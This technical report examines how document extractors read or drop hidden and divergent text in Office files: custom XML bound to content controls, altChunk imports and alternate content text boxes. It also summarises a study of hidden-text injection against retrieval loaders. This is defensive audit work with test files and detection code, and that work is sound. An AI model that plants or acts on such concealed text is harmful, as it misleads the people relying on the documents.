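The PowerPoint extractors mostly erred by returning text that the slides don't show. markitdown returned nine hidden channels, including text beyond the slide's edge, hidden slides, speaker notes, alternative text, shape names and the slide master (the template behind the slides). The only visible channel that PowerPoint extractors dropped was the newer version inside an alternate content block, which PowerPoint displays but only Tika returned.

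The Word extractors mostly read too little. Li's Word files had ten visible channels, and only two came through in every extractor. The other eight included headers, footers, footnotes, endnotes, text boxes, content controls (fillable fields in the page) and tracked insertions. python-docx and unstructured each dropped six channels.

Li's examples of hidden channels are hidden runs, which python-docx and markitdown both return, and a picture's alternative text. Li does not list all 31 channels, so it is unclear which others the Word counts include. Custom XML and field codes may be among them, because Li mentions both when explaining which channels to leave out of a later count. Li reports no result for `altChunk`, embedded objects or remote templates. An auditor therefore has to run the marker file for four or five of the six carriers, because these counts don't show whether an extractor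 returns them.

The totals are also a poor way to rank the tools. python-docx returns only one hidden channel in Word files, but largely because it reads so little of the file. Liu and colleagues saw the same thing when they tested nine Word extractors on eight hidden constructs. python-docx, unstructured and LibreOffice's text conversion each returned one of the eight, while markitdown returned six. Li's figure for markitdown is two, apparently because the two studies tested different places. The hidden run was the only construct that all nine tools returned, including LibreOffice, which can hide such text when it renders a page.

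### How common the hidden places are

Li then counted how often these constructs occur in 2,229 ordinary files, 917 of them spreadsheets. A construct counted only if it contained text or changed a displayed value, so an empty header did not count. Besides the hidden text, footers and speaker notes already mentioned, Li found headers in 24% of the Word documents, footnotes in 13% and text boxes in 12%. Among the presentations, 5% had text beyond the edge of a slide and 1% had a hidden slide.

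Li left custom XML, field codes and slide masters out of the count, reasoning that they "carry only template or metadata text" and that their presence therefore indicates no risk. That fairly describes their normal use. A field code usually contains something like the instruction for a page number, and an alarm for every document with page numbers would be useless.

The fact that the presence of custom XML or field codes indicates no risk is a weaker reason for excluding them, because Li acknowledges that the same is true of speaker notes and footers, yet counts both. The difference must then lie in the kind of text, but the format doesn't limit custom XML or field codes to metadata. The marker file has an arbitrary word in each, and `every_part` returns both words exactly as it returns the body. Word can also fill a content control from custom XML, so text stored there can appear on the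 page. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, six of the nine Word extractors returned an old value saved in the control, although Word showed the current one from the custom XML.

Such links between a control and custom XML seem to be rare. Liu and colleagues searched 2,000 ordinary Word documents and found them in under 2%. But that figure leaves out custom XML that is linked to nothing on the page, and they did not count field codes. Neither study measures how often these two carriers contain sentences a model could mistake for part of the document. Li's exclusion makes sense for estimating how often ordinary files mislead a typical extractor, but an auditor whose pipeline sweeps XML needs to know that frequency. The auditor could get it from the organisation's own files, for example by counting how many have a custom XML part or field code with more than a dozen words of text.

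Li's sample may also under-represent features that newer software adds, since forensic researchers had already described its government corpus in 2009. In a separate collection of Word files, Liu and colleagues found that unused fallback versions, alternative text and links whose visible text differs from their address were among the more common constructs, each appearing in between 2.75% and 16.5% of the documents.

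### The 2025 study of retrieval loaders

*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and widely cited paper, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. The extractors that turn documents into text for such a collection are called data loaders. The researchers applied 19 techniques for hiding or disguising text to Word, HTML and PDF files and ran the files through five popular loaders. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The researchers also reported high success rates on six complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

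The high figure is weak evidence about the six carriers. None of the technique families in Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, the code that accompanies the paper, is a custom XML part, `altChunk`, an alternate content block, a field code, an embedded object or a remote template. Some of the techniques add text that a person can't see, by making it tiny or transparent or by using hidden runs, a variant called `vanish`. Others disguise visible text with invisible characters between the letters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, stacked accents or codes that reverse the direction of the text. The toolkit also lists text hidden in metadata, which might have come close to custom XML, but marks it as a placeholder that does not work yet.

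The 74.4% figure also pools three file formats, and Liu and colleagues say only six of the techniques apply to Word files. The study is good evidence that loaders rarely check whether text is visible, but an auditor can't use it to predict what a loader will do with a field code or an imported HTML file.

The marker test can miss disguised text. A loader that copies a look-alike letter faithfully is working correctly, and a marker in plain letters would come through intact. But the model or search index still receives a string that looks right to a person and doesn't match the word it imitates. Finding these cases requires checking the characters themselves after extraction and before indexing, for example by searching for zero-width characters or words that mix alphabets.

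## Custom XML parts: data stored beside the page

A custom XML part is an XML file in the package whose tags an organisation or program has chosen. Word usually calls the first one `customXml/item1.xml`. It normally comes with a properties part, `customXml/itemProps1.xml`, which gives it an identifier. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files can all contain custom XML parts. According to Microsoft's *Custom XML parts overview*, a program can create or change one without starting Office.

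Word doesn't display these parts directly, so `QXCUSTOM` in the marker file never appears on the page. But Word can copy a value from a part into a field in the text, which leaves two copies in the file. If they differ, many extractors return the one the reader doesn't see.

### Who writes custom XML

Most custom XML parts come from ordinary office software. SharePoint, Microsoft's document management system, writes metadata such as a department or project code into the files it manages. Word stores the sources of a bibliography in one part and the details on a built-in cover page, including the abstract, in another. Systems that produce letters or contracts put each customer's data into a copy of a template. The example in Microsoft's *Using XML Mapping as Part of a Document Generation Solution in Word* (2011) is a customer letter with fields for the company, the contact's name and job title,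 and a phone number.

Custom XML markup is a separate feature with a similar name. It consists of `w:customXml` tags, also known as "pink tags", around text in the body. Microsoft removed it from Word in January 2010 after losing a patent case to the company i4i, and Microsoft's *The file contains custom XML elements which are no longer supported* recommends content controls as one replacement. The change caused some confusion, and that April White reassured a reader in *Creating Data-Bound Content Controls using the Open XML SDK* that custom XML parts still worked. Text between pink tags is ordinary body text, so a search for `w:t` elements returns it.

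Custom document properties are named values in `docProps/custom.xml`, which a user can view in the Advanced Properties window. They are separate from custom XML parts, and neither is necessarily copied along with the text. Bharadwaj (2026), in *Update/Refresh Custom Properties/CustomXmlParts on word post replacing content using base64*, replaced the contents of an open Word document with those of another file and found that the text changed but the custom properties and custom XML parts did not.

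### How a content control gets its text

A programmer can bind a content control (a `w:sdt` element) to a value in a custom XML part. The small test file below, which is separate from the marker file, binds one to a paper price.

```xml
<!-- customXml/item1.xml -->
<offer><supplier>Harrow Lane Paper</supplier><price>6.85</price></offer>

<!-- customXml/_rels/item1.xml.rels -->
<Relationship Id="rId1" Type=".../customXmlProps" Target="itemProps1.xml"/>

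<!-- customXml/itemProps1.xml -->
<ds:datastoreItem ds:itemID="{7D1C0F5E-3A52-4B0B-9E64-2C8A1F6B9D01}"
  xmlns:ds="http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/officeDocument/2006/customXml"/>

<!-- word/document.xml -->
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">Price per ream: </w:t></w:r>
  <w:sdt>
    <w:sdtPr>
      <w:dataBinding w:xpath="/offer/price"
        w:storeItemID="{7D1C0F5E-3A52-4B0B-9E64-2C8A1F6B9D01}"/>
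      <w:text/>
    </w:sdtPr>
    <w:sdtContent><w:r><w:t>4.10</w:t></w:r></w:sdtContent>
  </w:sdt>
</w:p>
```

Under the standard, a program that opens this file fills the control as follows:

1. It reads `w:dataBinding`, which has the ID of a custom XML part and an XPath expression, a path through the tags of an XML file.
2. It finds the custom XML part whose properties part has that ID. If the binding has no ID, it tries each custom XML part in turn and uses the first one in which the path leads to an element.
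3. It follows the path `/offer/price` in that part. If a path uses namespace prefixes, `w:prefixMappings` defines them.
4. It replaces the text in the control with the value it finds.

Microsoft's *DataBinding Class* reproduces this clause of the standard, including an example in which the control contains "old text", the XML contains "new text", and the program must display "new text". The standard's clause on `w:sdtContent`, available as docx4java's *sdtContent (Block-Level Structured Document Tag Content)*, describes the text inside the control as the "last known contents", to be treated as a cache. According to Microsoft's *Bind content controls to custom XML parts*, Word follows the same rule and displays the XML values in the controls when someone opens the document.

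The link also works in the other direction. In White's example, changing the name in a control from Eric White to Tai Yee changes it in the custom XML part too. Editing in Word therefore keeps the two copies the same. They usually diverge when another program changes only one of them.

### One file, two prices

By these rules, the reader of the test file sees a price of 6.85. The table shows what each route returns.

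| Route | Text |
|---|---|
| Word (human view) | `Price per ream: 6.85` |
| `body_text_nodes`, `body_wt` | `Price per ream: 4.10` |
| pandoc 3.8 | `Price per ream: 4.10` |
| python-docx, paragraph text | `Price per ream:` |
| `every_part` | `Price per ream: 4.10` and `Harrow Lane Paper6.85` |
| Rendering route | 6.85 or 4.10, depending on the renderer |

A buyer could approve a price of 6.85 in Word and then get a model's answer based on 4.10. A filter for hidden text would miss the old price, because it is an ordinary run in the body with no `w:vanish` and no unusual formatting. A filter for planted instructions would miss it too, because there are none.

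This can happen without an attacker. A system that generates documents may put new data in the custom XML part and leave the template's text in the control. The two copies then differ until someone saves the file in Word. In *howto correctly transform content controls with xml data*, Michael described a case where Word showed the new data but the preview in a document management system showed the template's old data. After he saved the file again from Word, the preview was correct.

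Such mismatches are likely in collections of machine-generated letters or contracts, because a pipeline that sends the files straight to a model never opens them in Word, which would update them.

### Which extractors open the part

Pandoc doesn't read custom XML parts. Its Word reader in version 3.8 (Rosenthal and Yakimov, *Text.Pandoc.Readers.Docx.Parse*) loads the body, footnotes, endnotes, comments, numbering, styles, relationships and any file in a folder called `media`. It replaces each content control with the contents of `w:sdtContent`, so the output has the cached price and no sign that another exists.

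docx2txt, which picks parts by file name, doesn't open it either. python-docx does load the part, but its text functions return nothing from it. They also skip content controls, as Li found for both python-docx and unstructured, which is why the price is missing from that row of the table.

There is less information about other libraries, so a tester has to run the two-price file through each one to see whether it applies bindings. In *Add support for Content Controls' DataBinding* (Vladislav, 2024), a customer asks the software company Telerik to make its document library show the linked data instead of the text in the control. Telerik marked the request as a duplicate of an earlier one.

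Rendering doesn't always solve the problem. In *Update CustomXmlPart does not Update the Linked Content Control (SDT)*, Philipp changed the custom XML with version 11.5 of the Aspose library and got a PDF that still had the old text. That version is now old, and the current one may behave differently. Running the two-price file through a pipeline's own renderer is an easy way to test this.

A raw XML sweep of the whole package takes everything because it selects files by extension, regardless of their purpose. `every_part` returns both prices, but it also drops the tags, so 6.85 is joined to the supplier's name and nothing identifies it as a price. Text from real files runs together in the same way. A sweep of a SharePoint document often contains `DocumentLibraryForm` three times in a row without spaces, from a part that lists the forms for viewing and editing the file's metadata. This text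 is harmless, but it may confuse an auditor who hasn't seen it before.

A coding agent that unpacks the file, as Li saw Claude Code and Antigravity do, is in a better position. A search for "price" finds `<price>6.85</price>` and the name of the file containing it, and the binding in `word/document.xml` shows which copy Word will display. The agent still has to follow the binding, because if it prints both files and picks one number, it may well pick the wrong one.

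PowerPoint has no content controls, so a custom XML part in a presentation never fills in text on a slide, but sweeps and agents still read it.

### Where Word's behavior is less predictable

The standard tells programs to ignore a binding on a rich text control, which can contain formatted text. Word instead ignores the control's type and turns the control into plain text, according to Microsoft's *2.1.193 Part 1 Section 17.5.2.6, dataBinding (XML Mapping)*. An extractor that followed the standard exactly would return the copy cached in the document body, while Word would show the one stored in the custom XML part.

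Word 2013 added proper support for binding rich text. Microsoft's *Content controls in Word* describes how the custom XML part stores the formatted content as flat OPC, a Word package written as a single XML file. The stored content can itself include hidden runs and other carriers of unrendered content. These bindings can use `w15:dataBinding` instead of `w:dataBinding`, as in the sample in the forum thread *Custom XML mapped by Aspose.Word removed after editing document*, so a search for `w:dataBinding` alone can miss them.

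The same sample has an attribute called `storeItemChecksum`. Microsoft's *Word Extensions to the Office Open XML (.docx) File Format* defines it as a checksum of the custom XML part and explains how to compute it, but the definition doesn't cover how Word uses it. Word might skip the update when the part hasn't changed, so an altered cached price could stay on the page. To find out, a tester can save a bound document from a current version of Word, check that it has the attribute, change only the text in `w:sdtContent`, and open the file again. The attribute doesn't protect against tampering, because anyone can change the part and compute a matching checksum.

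What people see may also depend on whether they use Word on the desktop or in a browser. Matt_Fitzmaurice (2022), in *Refresh Word Content Controls when linked CustomXml changes*, complained that Word Online doesn't update the controls when the linked data changes, and another developer was still asking for a fix in March 2024. If colleagues review files in the browser, it makes sense to run the two-price test there too.

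### Comparing the two copies

The function below lists both values for every bound control. `body` is the root of `word/document.xml`, and `stores` maps each ID to the root of its custom XML part. An auditor can build `stores` during the relationship walk by following each relationship whose type ends in `/customXmlProps` and reading `ds:itemID`. The function requires XML parsed with lxml, because Python's built-in parser supports only part of XPath.

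```python
import re

W = "{http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/wordprocessingml/2006/main}"
W15 = "{http://schemas.microsoft.com/office/word/2012/wordml}"

def bound_controls(body, stores):
    for b in body.iter(W + "dataBinding", W15 + "dataBinding"):
        control = b.getparent().getparent()
        cached = "".join(t.text or "" for t in control.iter(W + "t"))
        given = dict(re.findall(r"xmlns:(\S+?)\s*=\s*['\"](.*?)['\"]",
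                                b.get(W + "prefixMappings", "")))
        wanted = b.get(W + "storeItemID")
        stored = None
        for item_id, part in stores.items():
            if stored is not None or wanted not in (None, item_id):
                continue
            prefixes = given or {p: u for p, u in part.nsmap.items() if p}
            hits = part.xpath(b.get(W + "xpath"), namespaces=prefixes)
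            if hits:
                hit = hits[0]
                stored = hit if isinstance(hit, str) else "".join(hit.itertext())
        yield b.get(W + "xpath"), cached, stored
```

For the test file, the function yields `/offer/price`, `4.10` and `6.85`. It should also run on headers and footers, which can contain bound controls too, as White confirmed to a reader. If `stored` is `None`, the path matched nothing, and the cached text is the best guess at what Word shows. Dates and drop-down lists need some care because Word may display a value in a different form from the one stored in the XML.

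A mismatch is a good reason to look at a file, but it doesn't prove tampering, because newly generated documents have mismatches too.

### Telling ordinary contents from suspicious ones

An auditor should find custom XML parts by relationship type, since the folder name is only a convention. The auditor can then sort them roughly by the namespace of the root element, because bibliographies, cover pages and SharePoint metadata each have their own. The properties part can also list the schemas that the data follows, as the example in docx4java's *datastoreItem (Custom XML Data Properties)* shows. None of this proves where the data came from. As White points out, a custom XML part can hold XML from any source with any schema, and an attacker can copy a familiar namespace.

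The text itself is more informative. Most ordinary values are short, such as a name, date or code, though an abstract or the title of a cited work can be longer. Full sentences addressed to a reader or an AI system are out of place, as is a long passage in an element that no control is bound to and no familiar program uses. Being unbound is not suspicious in itself, because SharePoint writes plenty of data that never appears on the page.

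### What removing the part breaks

Deleting custom XML to clean a file can change the visible text. Under the standard, a binding whose ID matches no part is not connected. Word can then show only the cached text, and the price on the page changes from 6.85 to 4.10. If the binding has no ID, its path might match an element in another part, and a third value could appear.

A pipeline that deletes the part before extracting the text therefore gives the model a price that the sender's readers never saw. Checking the model's answer against the cleaned file won't reveal the error, because both contain 4.10.

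Removing custom XML also affects other programs. A contract system can no longer read its data from the file, SharePoint loses metadata, and Word loses the list of sources it needs to rebuild a bibliography. These losses also occur when a person removes custom XML with Word's Document Inspector. A pipeline that only needs text has no reason to delete anything. It can put the stored values into the bound controls, leave the custom XML part out of the model's input, and keep the original file for the auditor.

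## altChunk: whole documents imported when the file is opened

An `altChunk` element marks a place in a Word file where Word should import another document, stored as a separate part of the same package. The imported document, or chunk, can be a web page, an RTF file, plain text or another .docx file. Someone who opens the file in Word sees the chunk's text as ordinary paragraphs, but most extractors skip it.

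Programs usually create the files that contain `altChunk`. Microsoft's *using xhtml in a wordprocessingml document* describes developers who collect formatted text in a web form and want to put it in a Word file. With `altChunk`, they can store the HTML as it is and let Word convert it. Microsoft's *How to Use altChunk for Document Assembly* has sample code that does this with an HTML string.

### From anchor to page

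The marker file contains a chunk with one sentence. Four places in the package are involved:

```xml
<!-- word/document.xml -->
<w:altChunk r:id="rId4"/>

<!-- word/_rels/document.xml.rels -->
<Relationship Id="rId4" Type=".../aFChunk" Target="chunk1.html"/>

<!-- [Content_Types].xml -->
<Default Extension="html" ContentType="text/html"/>

<!-- word/chunk1.html -->
<html><body><p>Orders arrive on Fridays. QXCHUNK</p></body></html>
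```

When someone opens the file, Word does the following:

1. It reaches the anchor, `w:altChunk`, and reads its relationship ID.
2. It looks up that ID in the .rels file of the part that contains the anchor, and finds `chunk1.html`.
3. It checks the content type of that part to decide how to read it.
4. It converts the HTML to Word paragraphs and displays them at the anchor.
5. If the person saves the file, Word writes those paragraphs into `word/document.xml` as normal `w:p` elements, without the anchor.

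The standard allows a program to write the imported content back as regular WordprocessingML "without distinction to its origin", according to the clause in docx4java's *altChunk (Anchor for Imported External Content)*. After that, nothing in the text shows that it was once a web page. Opening and closing the file without saving doesn't change the stored copy.

Under the same clause, an anchor can be in the body, a table cell, header, footer, footnote, endnote, comment or text box. The relationship for an anchor in a header is in the header's own .rels file, so a search limited to `word/document.xml` and its relationships will not find every chunk.

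### The formats Word imports

The standard lets each program choose which formats it can import. Word accepts ten content types, according to Microsoft's *2.1.527 Part 1 Section 17.17.2.1, altChunk*:

| Format | Content type |
|---|---|
| HTML | `text/html` |
| XHTML | `application/xhtml+xml` |
| MHTML, a web page and its pictures in one file | `message/rfc822` |
| RTF | `application/rtf` |
| Plain text | `text/plain` |
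| Word 2003 XML or flat OPC | `application/xml` |
| .docx | `application/vnd.openxmlformats-officedocument.wordprocessingml.document.main+xml` |
| .dotx (template) | `application/vnd.openxmlformats-officedocument.wordprocessingml.template.main+xml` |
| .docm (document with macros) | `application/vnd.ms-word.document.macroEnabled.main+xml` |
| .dotm (template with macros) | `application/vnd.ms-word.template.macroEnabledTemplate.main+xml` |

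An auditor needs to decode a chunk before searching it, and the difficulty depends on the format. An imported .docx is a ZIP archive even though its content type ends in `+xml`, so a program that parses it as XML because of that type will fail. An MHTML file may store its text in base64, which encodes data as plain characters, in which case searching the raw file for a phrase finds nothing. RTF writes many accented letters as codes.

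Under the standard, a program that can't import a chunk's format should ignore the chunk and continue with the rest of the file. If possible, it should also indicate that it left something out. That notice matters to an extractor's users because an omitted paragraph leaves no gap in plain text.

### Why extractors drop the text

Pandoc 3.8, for example, drops chunks without recording a warning. In its source code (Rosenthal and Yakimov), the function that converts the children of the body handles only formulas, paragraphs and tables, and raises an error for any other element, including `w:altChunk`. The code that calls the function catches the error, adds nothing to the output and moves on to the next element. Pandoc uses the same function for table cells and footnotes, so it drops chunks there too.

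Mammoth, a library that converts Word files to HTML, also skips the chunk but reports it. Lightrun's *Can mammoth read word documents created with html-docx-js?*, a copy of a GitHub issue that was still open when Lightrun copied it, describes a Word file made with html-docx-js, a JavaScript library that stores HTML as a chunk. Mammoth returned the message "An unrecognised element was ignored: w:altChunk" for this file. The message appeared in mammoth's list of messages and not on the console, so a pipeline that keeps only the converted text will discard it.

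In 2017 another user, carlelieser, described a workaround on the same issue. The code looks for the exact string `<w:altChunk r:id="htmlChunk" />` and, if it finds it, takes the text between the HTML body tags. This works for html-docx-js, which always uses that ID, but it would miss the chunk in the marker file, whose ID is `rId4`.

python-docx leaves the chunk out because of how it defines a paragraph. A `Paragraph` object wraps a `w:p` element, according to python-docx's *Text-related objects*, and the anchor is a separate element beside the paragraphs. A script that joins the text of `document.paragraphs` therefore passes over it. The marker test's log will still list `chunk1.html`, although `QXCHUNK` isn't in the output.

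If all of a document's text is in one chunk, these extractors return almost nothing, and somebody will probably notice. A single chunk between ordinary paragraphs is more dangerous because its absence is harder to spot. Suppose a program builds a supplier report and inserts the payment terms as HTML from a web form. The extracted text skips from the section before the terms to the section after, and a model asked about the terms will answer that the report doesn't give any.

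Rendering the file may not help, because the renderer may not support chunks. Lightrun's *HTML (altchunk) not supported/displayed when opening in LibreOffice* records that a user of the docx-templates library found LibreOffice didn't display the library's HTML chunks at all. Yarn's *html-to-docx*, which describes a competing converter, says that neither Google Docs nor LibreOffice Writer supports them. Neither source gives a LibreOffice version, and a current one may support chunks.

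Support can also differ by format within one product. *Support for HTML inserted via altChunk* reports that GemBox's document library at first converted only .docx chunks to PDF, and added HTML after a customer requested it. A test with an imported .docx would have passed while HTML chunks were still missing. Word also varies a little between platforms. In *Mac Word 2019 does not display MHTML images*, a user reports that Word for Windows showed an MHTML chunk with its picture, while Word for Mac showed only the text.

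A renderer that imports chunks can produce duplicate text. *Remove AltChunk Referenced File from OOXML Word DOCX Document using C# .NET*, by Michael_Koll, describes a file whose chunk repeated the document's own body, and the Aspose library rendered everything twice.

### Apache Tika treats the chunk as an embedded file

Apache Tika originally skipped chunks too. In issue TIKA-4124, a contributor pointed out that documents made with tools such as docx4j sometimes contain HTML that Tika didn't parse. The proposed fix, a few lines of Java, passes the target of any relationship whose type ends in `aFChunk` to the function that handles embedded files, which parses the chunk as a separate document.

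The change seems to have arrived in Apache Tika 2.9.1, released in October 2023. Tika labels each embedded file with a type, such as attachment or macro. The 2.9.1 list in Apache Tika's *Enum TikaCoreProperties.EmbeddedResourceType* includes `ALTERNATE_FORMAT_CHUNK`, which is not in the 2.9.0 list. Version 3.0.0 still has it. The label is stored in the embedded file's metadata, so a pipeline that keeps only the text can't tell imported paragraphs from an attachment.

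Treating a chunk as an embedded file has three consequences that an auditor should test:

- **Position.** The proposed code runs separately from the code that writes the body, so the imported text may come after the body and not at the anchor. A chunk between two visible sentences will show where it lands.
- **Missing anchors.** The proposed code checks the relationship and ignores the anchor. If the released code does the same, a chunk that has a relationship but no `w:altChunk` element is hidden but read: Word has no place to import it, and Tika returns its text anyway.
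- **Settings.** A pipeline that turns off embedded files, perhaps to keep attachments away from the model, would lose imported paragraphs that the reader sees.

The third consequence became more likely with Tika 4.0.0, released in August 2026. A program can call one of Tika's specific parsers directly instead of `AutoDetectParser`, which picks the parser for each file. Earlier versions then set up an `AutoDetectParser` for the embedded files. According to Apache Tika's *Release 4.0.0* (2026), the new version skips those files "with no content and no exception" unless the program supplies a parser. A pipeline that upgrades without changing its code may therefore stop reading chunks without an error message.

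### Text hidden inside the imported HTML

HTML has its own ways to hide text. When Word imports a web page and Tika parses the same page, two programs decide independently what counts as its text. The chunk below is a separate test file that brings out the differences:

```html
<html>
<head><style>.quiet { display: none }</style></head>
<body>
  <p>QXPLAIN</p>
  <p style="display:none">QXINLINE</p>
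  <p class="quiet">QXCLASS</p>
  <!--[if mso]><p>QXMSO</p><![endif]-->
  <p><img src="logo.png" alt="QXALT"></p>
</body>
</html>
```

A web browser shows only `QXPLAIN`, along with the alternative text if the picture is missing. A simple HTML extractor that collects the text between tags without applying styles returns `QXPLAIN`, `QXINLINE` and `QXCLASS`. It leaves out `QXMSO`, which is inside a conditional comment. Microsoft's software can interpret such comments, so Word may display that paragraph.

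Documentation is little help in predicting what Word will do. White and awptimus's thread *altChunk html img alt text* is about a picture's alternative text, which apparently doesn't survive the import. White calls the import "a black box" that developers can't control. awptimus then found that Word supports its own dialect of HTML inside a chunk, including the markup it uses for footnotes when it exports a document as a web page. An ordinary HTML parser doesn't support that dialect, so it is bound to read some files differently from Word.

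The only dependable check is to open the test file in Word. For `QXINLINE`, Word could do one of three things:

- It could drop the paragraph, and an extractor that parses the HTML would then return text that no reader sees.
- It could ignore the style and show the paragraph, in which case an extractor that applies styles would omit visible text.
- It could import the paragraph as a hidden run. The text would then be invisible on the page but would stay in the document, and would become an ordinary `w:vanish` run when somebody saved the file.

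The text extracted from a chunk could also change when the extractor is upgraded. Tika replaced its HTML parser, TagSoup, with JSoup in version 3.0, and the two may treat malformed HTML differently.

RTF and .docx chunks can also contain unrendered content. RTF marks hidden text with the code `\v`, and an imported .docx can contain any of the carriers in this report, including another `altChunk`. An auditor who finds a .docx chunk should run the relationship walk on it as on any other package.

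### The same file before and after saving

When Word saves the file, it moves the chunk from a part that few extractors read to the one that nearly all of them read. The table traces `QXCHUNK` through a copy of the marker file, assuming Word has imported the HTML as an ordinary paragraph.

| Extractor | Before saving in Word | After saving in Word |
|---|---|---|
| `every_part`, `body_text_nodes`, `body_wt` | – | read |
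| pandoc 3.8 | – | read |
| python-docx, paragraph text | – | read |
| mammoth | –, with a message | read |
| Tika 2.9.1 or later, embedded files on | read as an embedded file | read as body text |

Suppose one colleague downloads the report and uploads it to an assistant, while another opens it in Word and saves it before uploading it. The assistant can answer the second colleague's question about deliveries but not the first's, even though neither has edited the text and a reader sees the same sentence in both versions. The difference is hard to trace afterwards if nobody has kept the original file.

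Saving can also expose hidden text to extraction tools. If Word imports a `display:none` paragraph as a hidden run, python-docx and pandoc would both miss the text in the original file but return it from the saved one. An audit of the original would then be correct but would not apply to the saved copy in circulation.

For these reasons, testing an extractor on a document that someone has already opened and saved in Word does not show how it handles chunks. The test requires a file straight from the program that made it, which is also what automated systems usually receive.

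### Finding chunks despite two spellings

The standard gives the relationship type for chunks inconsistently, which matters to a scanner that searches by type. The clause on `altChunk` ends the type in `afChunk`, while the clause on the imported part ends it in `aFChunk`, with a capital F. Microsoft notes that Word uses the second. The older text that docx4java reproduces adds a third version, because its rule omits the `/relationships/` folder that its own example includes.

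A scanner that copies the spelling from the `altChunk` clause and compares strings exactly will miss every chunk that uses Word's spelling and report ordinary files as clean. The code proposed for Tika matches only Word's spelling, `aFChunk`, and would skip a file that uses the other. Changing one letter in a copy of the marker file is an easy way to test whether Word imports such a file.

The standard also requires the relationship to have `TargetMode="Internal"`, but a scanner shouldn't rely on the attribute being present. Attackers have left it out of Word files that use chunks to carry RTF exploits. *The Tale of Two Exploits* (Shah, 2023) analyses one such file, from a campaign against government bodies, and reports that Office processed the chunk anyway. *Microsoft Office Russian Dolls* (Mertens, 2025) analyses another.

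Starting from the anchor avoids all of these problems. The function below searches every XML part that has relationships and follows the ID, regardless of the type. It ignores namespaces because files in the strict variant of the format use different ones.

```python
import posixpath
import zipfile
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET

def local(name):
    return name.rsplit("}", 1)[-1]

def chunks(path):
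    """Part with the anchor, and the relationship's type and target."""
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
        names = set(z.namelist())
        for name in names:
            folder, base = posixpath.split(name)
            rels_name = posixpath.join(folder, "_rels", base + ".rels")
            if not name.endswith(".xml") or rels_name not in names:
                continue
            rels = {r.get("Id"): r for r in ET.fromstring(z.read(rels_name))}
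            for element in ET.fromstring(z.read(name)).iter():
                if local(element.tag) == "altChunk":
                    rid = next((v for k, v in element.attrib.items()
                                if local(k) == "id"), None)
                    rel = rels.get(rid, {})
                    yield name, rel.get("Type"), rel.get("Target")
```

For the marker file, it returns `word/document.xml`, the type ending in `aFChunk`, and `chunk1.html`. An auditor can compare this list with the relationships found during the walk whose type ends in `afchunk`, ignoring case. A relationship found only in the walk points to a chunk without an anchor, which Word doesn't display.

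If the function finds a chunk whose text is missing from the extractor's output, the model will receive an incomplete document unless the pipeline intervenes. The pipeline can parse the chunk separately and insert its text at the anchor, or stop and request a copy that someone has saved in Word.

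## Alternate content: two versions of the same text box

Word usually saves a text box twice, once in its current format and once in an older format for programs that can't read the new one. Each copy has its own text, and Word shows only one of them. An extractor may return either copy, both or neither, so if the copies differ, the model can receive text that Word doesn't show.

The element that contains both copies is `mc:AlternateContent`. The paragraph below has a text box on a supplier report, and its two copies contradict each other:

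```xml
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">Supplier status: </w:t></w:r>
  <w:r>
    <mc:AlternateContent>
      <mc:Choice Requires="wps">
        <w:drawing>
          <!-- position, size and other wrappers -->
          <wps:wsp><wps:txbx><w:txbxContent>
            <w:p><w:r><w:t>approved</w:t></w:r></w:p>
          </w:txbxContent></wps:txbx></wps:wsp>
        </w:drawing>
      </mc:Choice>
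      <mc:Fallback>
        <w:pict>
          <v:shape><v:textbox><w:txbxContent>
            <w:p><w:r><w:t>rejected</w:t></w:r></w:p>
          </w:txbxContent></v:textbox></v:shape>
        </w:pict>
      </mc:Fallback>
    </mc:AlternateContent>
  </w:r>
</w:p>
```

### Why there are two copies

The copy in `mc:Choice` uses DrawingML with Microsoft's own tags for Word shapes, which have the prefix `wps` and are not part of the standard. For its older versions, Word adds a copy in VML, an earlier drawing format that the standard does cover, as Apache OpenOffice Wiki's *OOXML/Markup Compatibility and Extensibility* explains. Microsoft's *2.2.7 WordprocessingML Drawing* requires a block for a Word drawing to sit inside a run and have exactly one Choice and one Fallback.

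The standard has rules for a block's tags and attributes, but it doesn't require the text in its branches to match. In a file that Word has just saved, the texts should match because Word wrote both from the same box. They can differ after another program edits the file. For example, Gabor, a user of the Java library docx4j, describes an application that fills text boxes in Word templates with data. If such a program finds only one copy of a box, it fills that copy and leaves the template's text in the other. Someone could also create a mismatch on purpose with a text editor.

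### The selection rule

ISO/IEC 29500-3 defines how a program chooses a branch, and Ecma International's *ECMA-376-3, 5* (2015) contains the matching text. The program works through a block as follows:

1. It checks the Choice elements in order. Each has a `Requires` attribute listing one or more prefixes, and each prefix is the file's abbreviation for a namespace, the address that identifies a set of tags.
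2. It selects the first Choice for which it understands every namespace listed.
3. If it selects no Choice, it selects the Fallback.
4. It replaces the whole block with the contents of the selected branch. If there is no Fallback to select, it removes the block.
5. It does the same for any blocks nested inside the selected branch.

ISO (2015) defines an understood namespace as one whose elements and attributes the program can process, so the right branch depends on which program is reading the file. In one of the standard's examples, three programs that understand different versions of a drawing vocabulary correctly produce three different results from the same file.

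Current Word supports the `wps` namespace and shows "approved". An extractor that doesn't support it can follow the standard exactly and still return "rejected". To match what a person sees in Word, it has to return the version Word displays, even if it can't draw the shape.

### What each program returns

The table gives the expected result for the example, based on each program's source code or documentation.

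| Program | Branch | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Current Word (human view) | Choice | `Supplier status:` and `approved` in the box |
| `every_part`, `body_text_nodes`, `body_wt` | both | `Supplier status: approvedrejected` |
| mammoth, markitdown | Fallback | `Supplier status:`, then `rejected` as a new paragraph |
| pandoc 3.8 | Fallback | `rejected` |
| ImageGear | Fallback | `rejected` in the box |
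| python-docx, paragraph text | neither | `Supplier status:` |
| LibreOffice | Choice | `approved` in the box |

A raw XML sweep extracts both versions, so the contradiction is at least visible, though a model may not be able to interpret "approvedrejected". A program that takes the Fallback extracts only "rejected". If a manager sees "approved" in Word and then asks an assistant whether the supplier passed, the assistant will say no, and nothing in the extracted text will suggest a problem.

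### Programs that take the Fallback

ImageGear is a toolkit for loading and converting documents. Its manual, Accusoft's *Alternate Content*, explains that the program considers only the Fallback, because the Fallback has standard elements while the Choice usually has content outside the standard. This affects the rendering route too, because a page image made with ImageGear would show "rejected".

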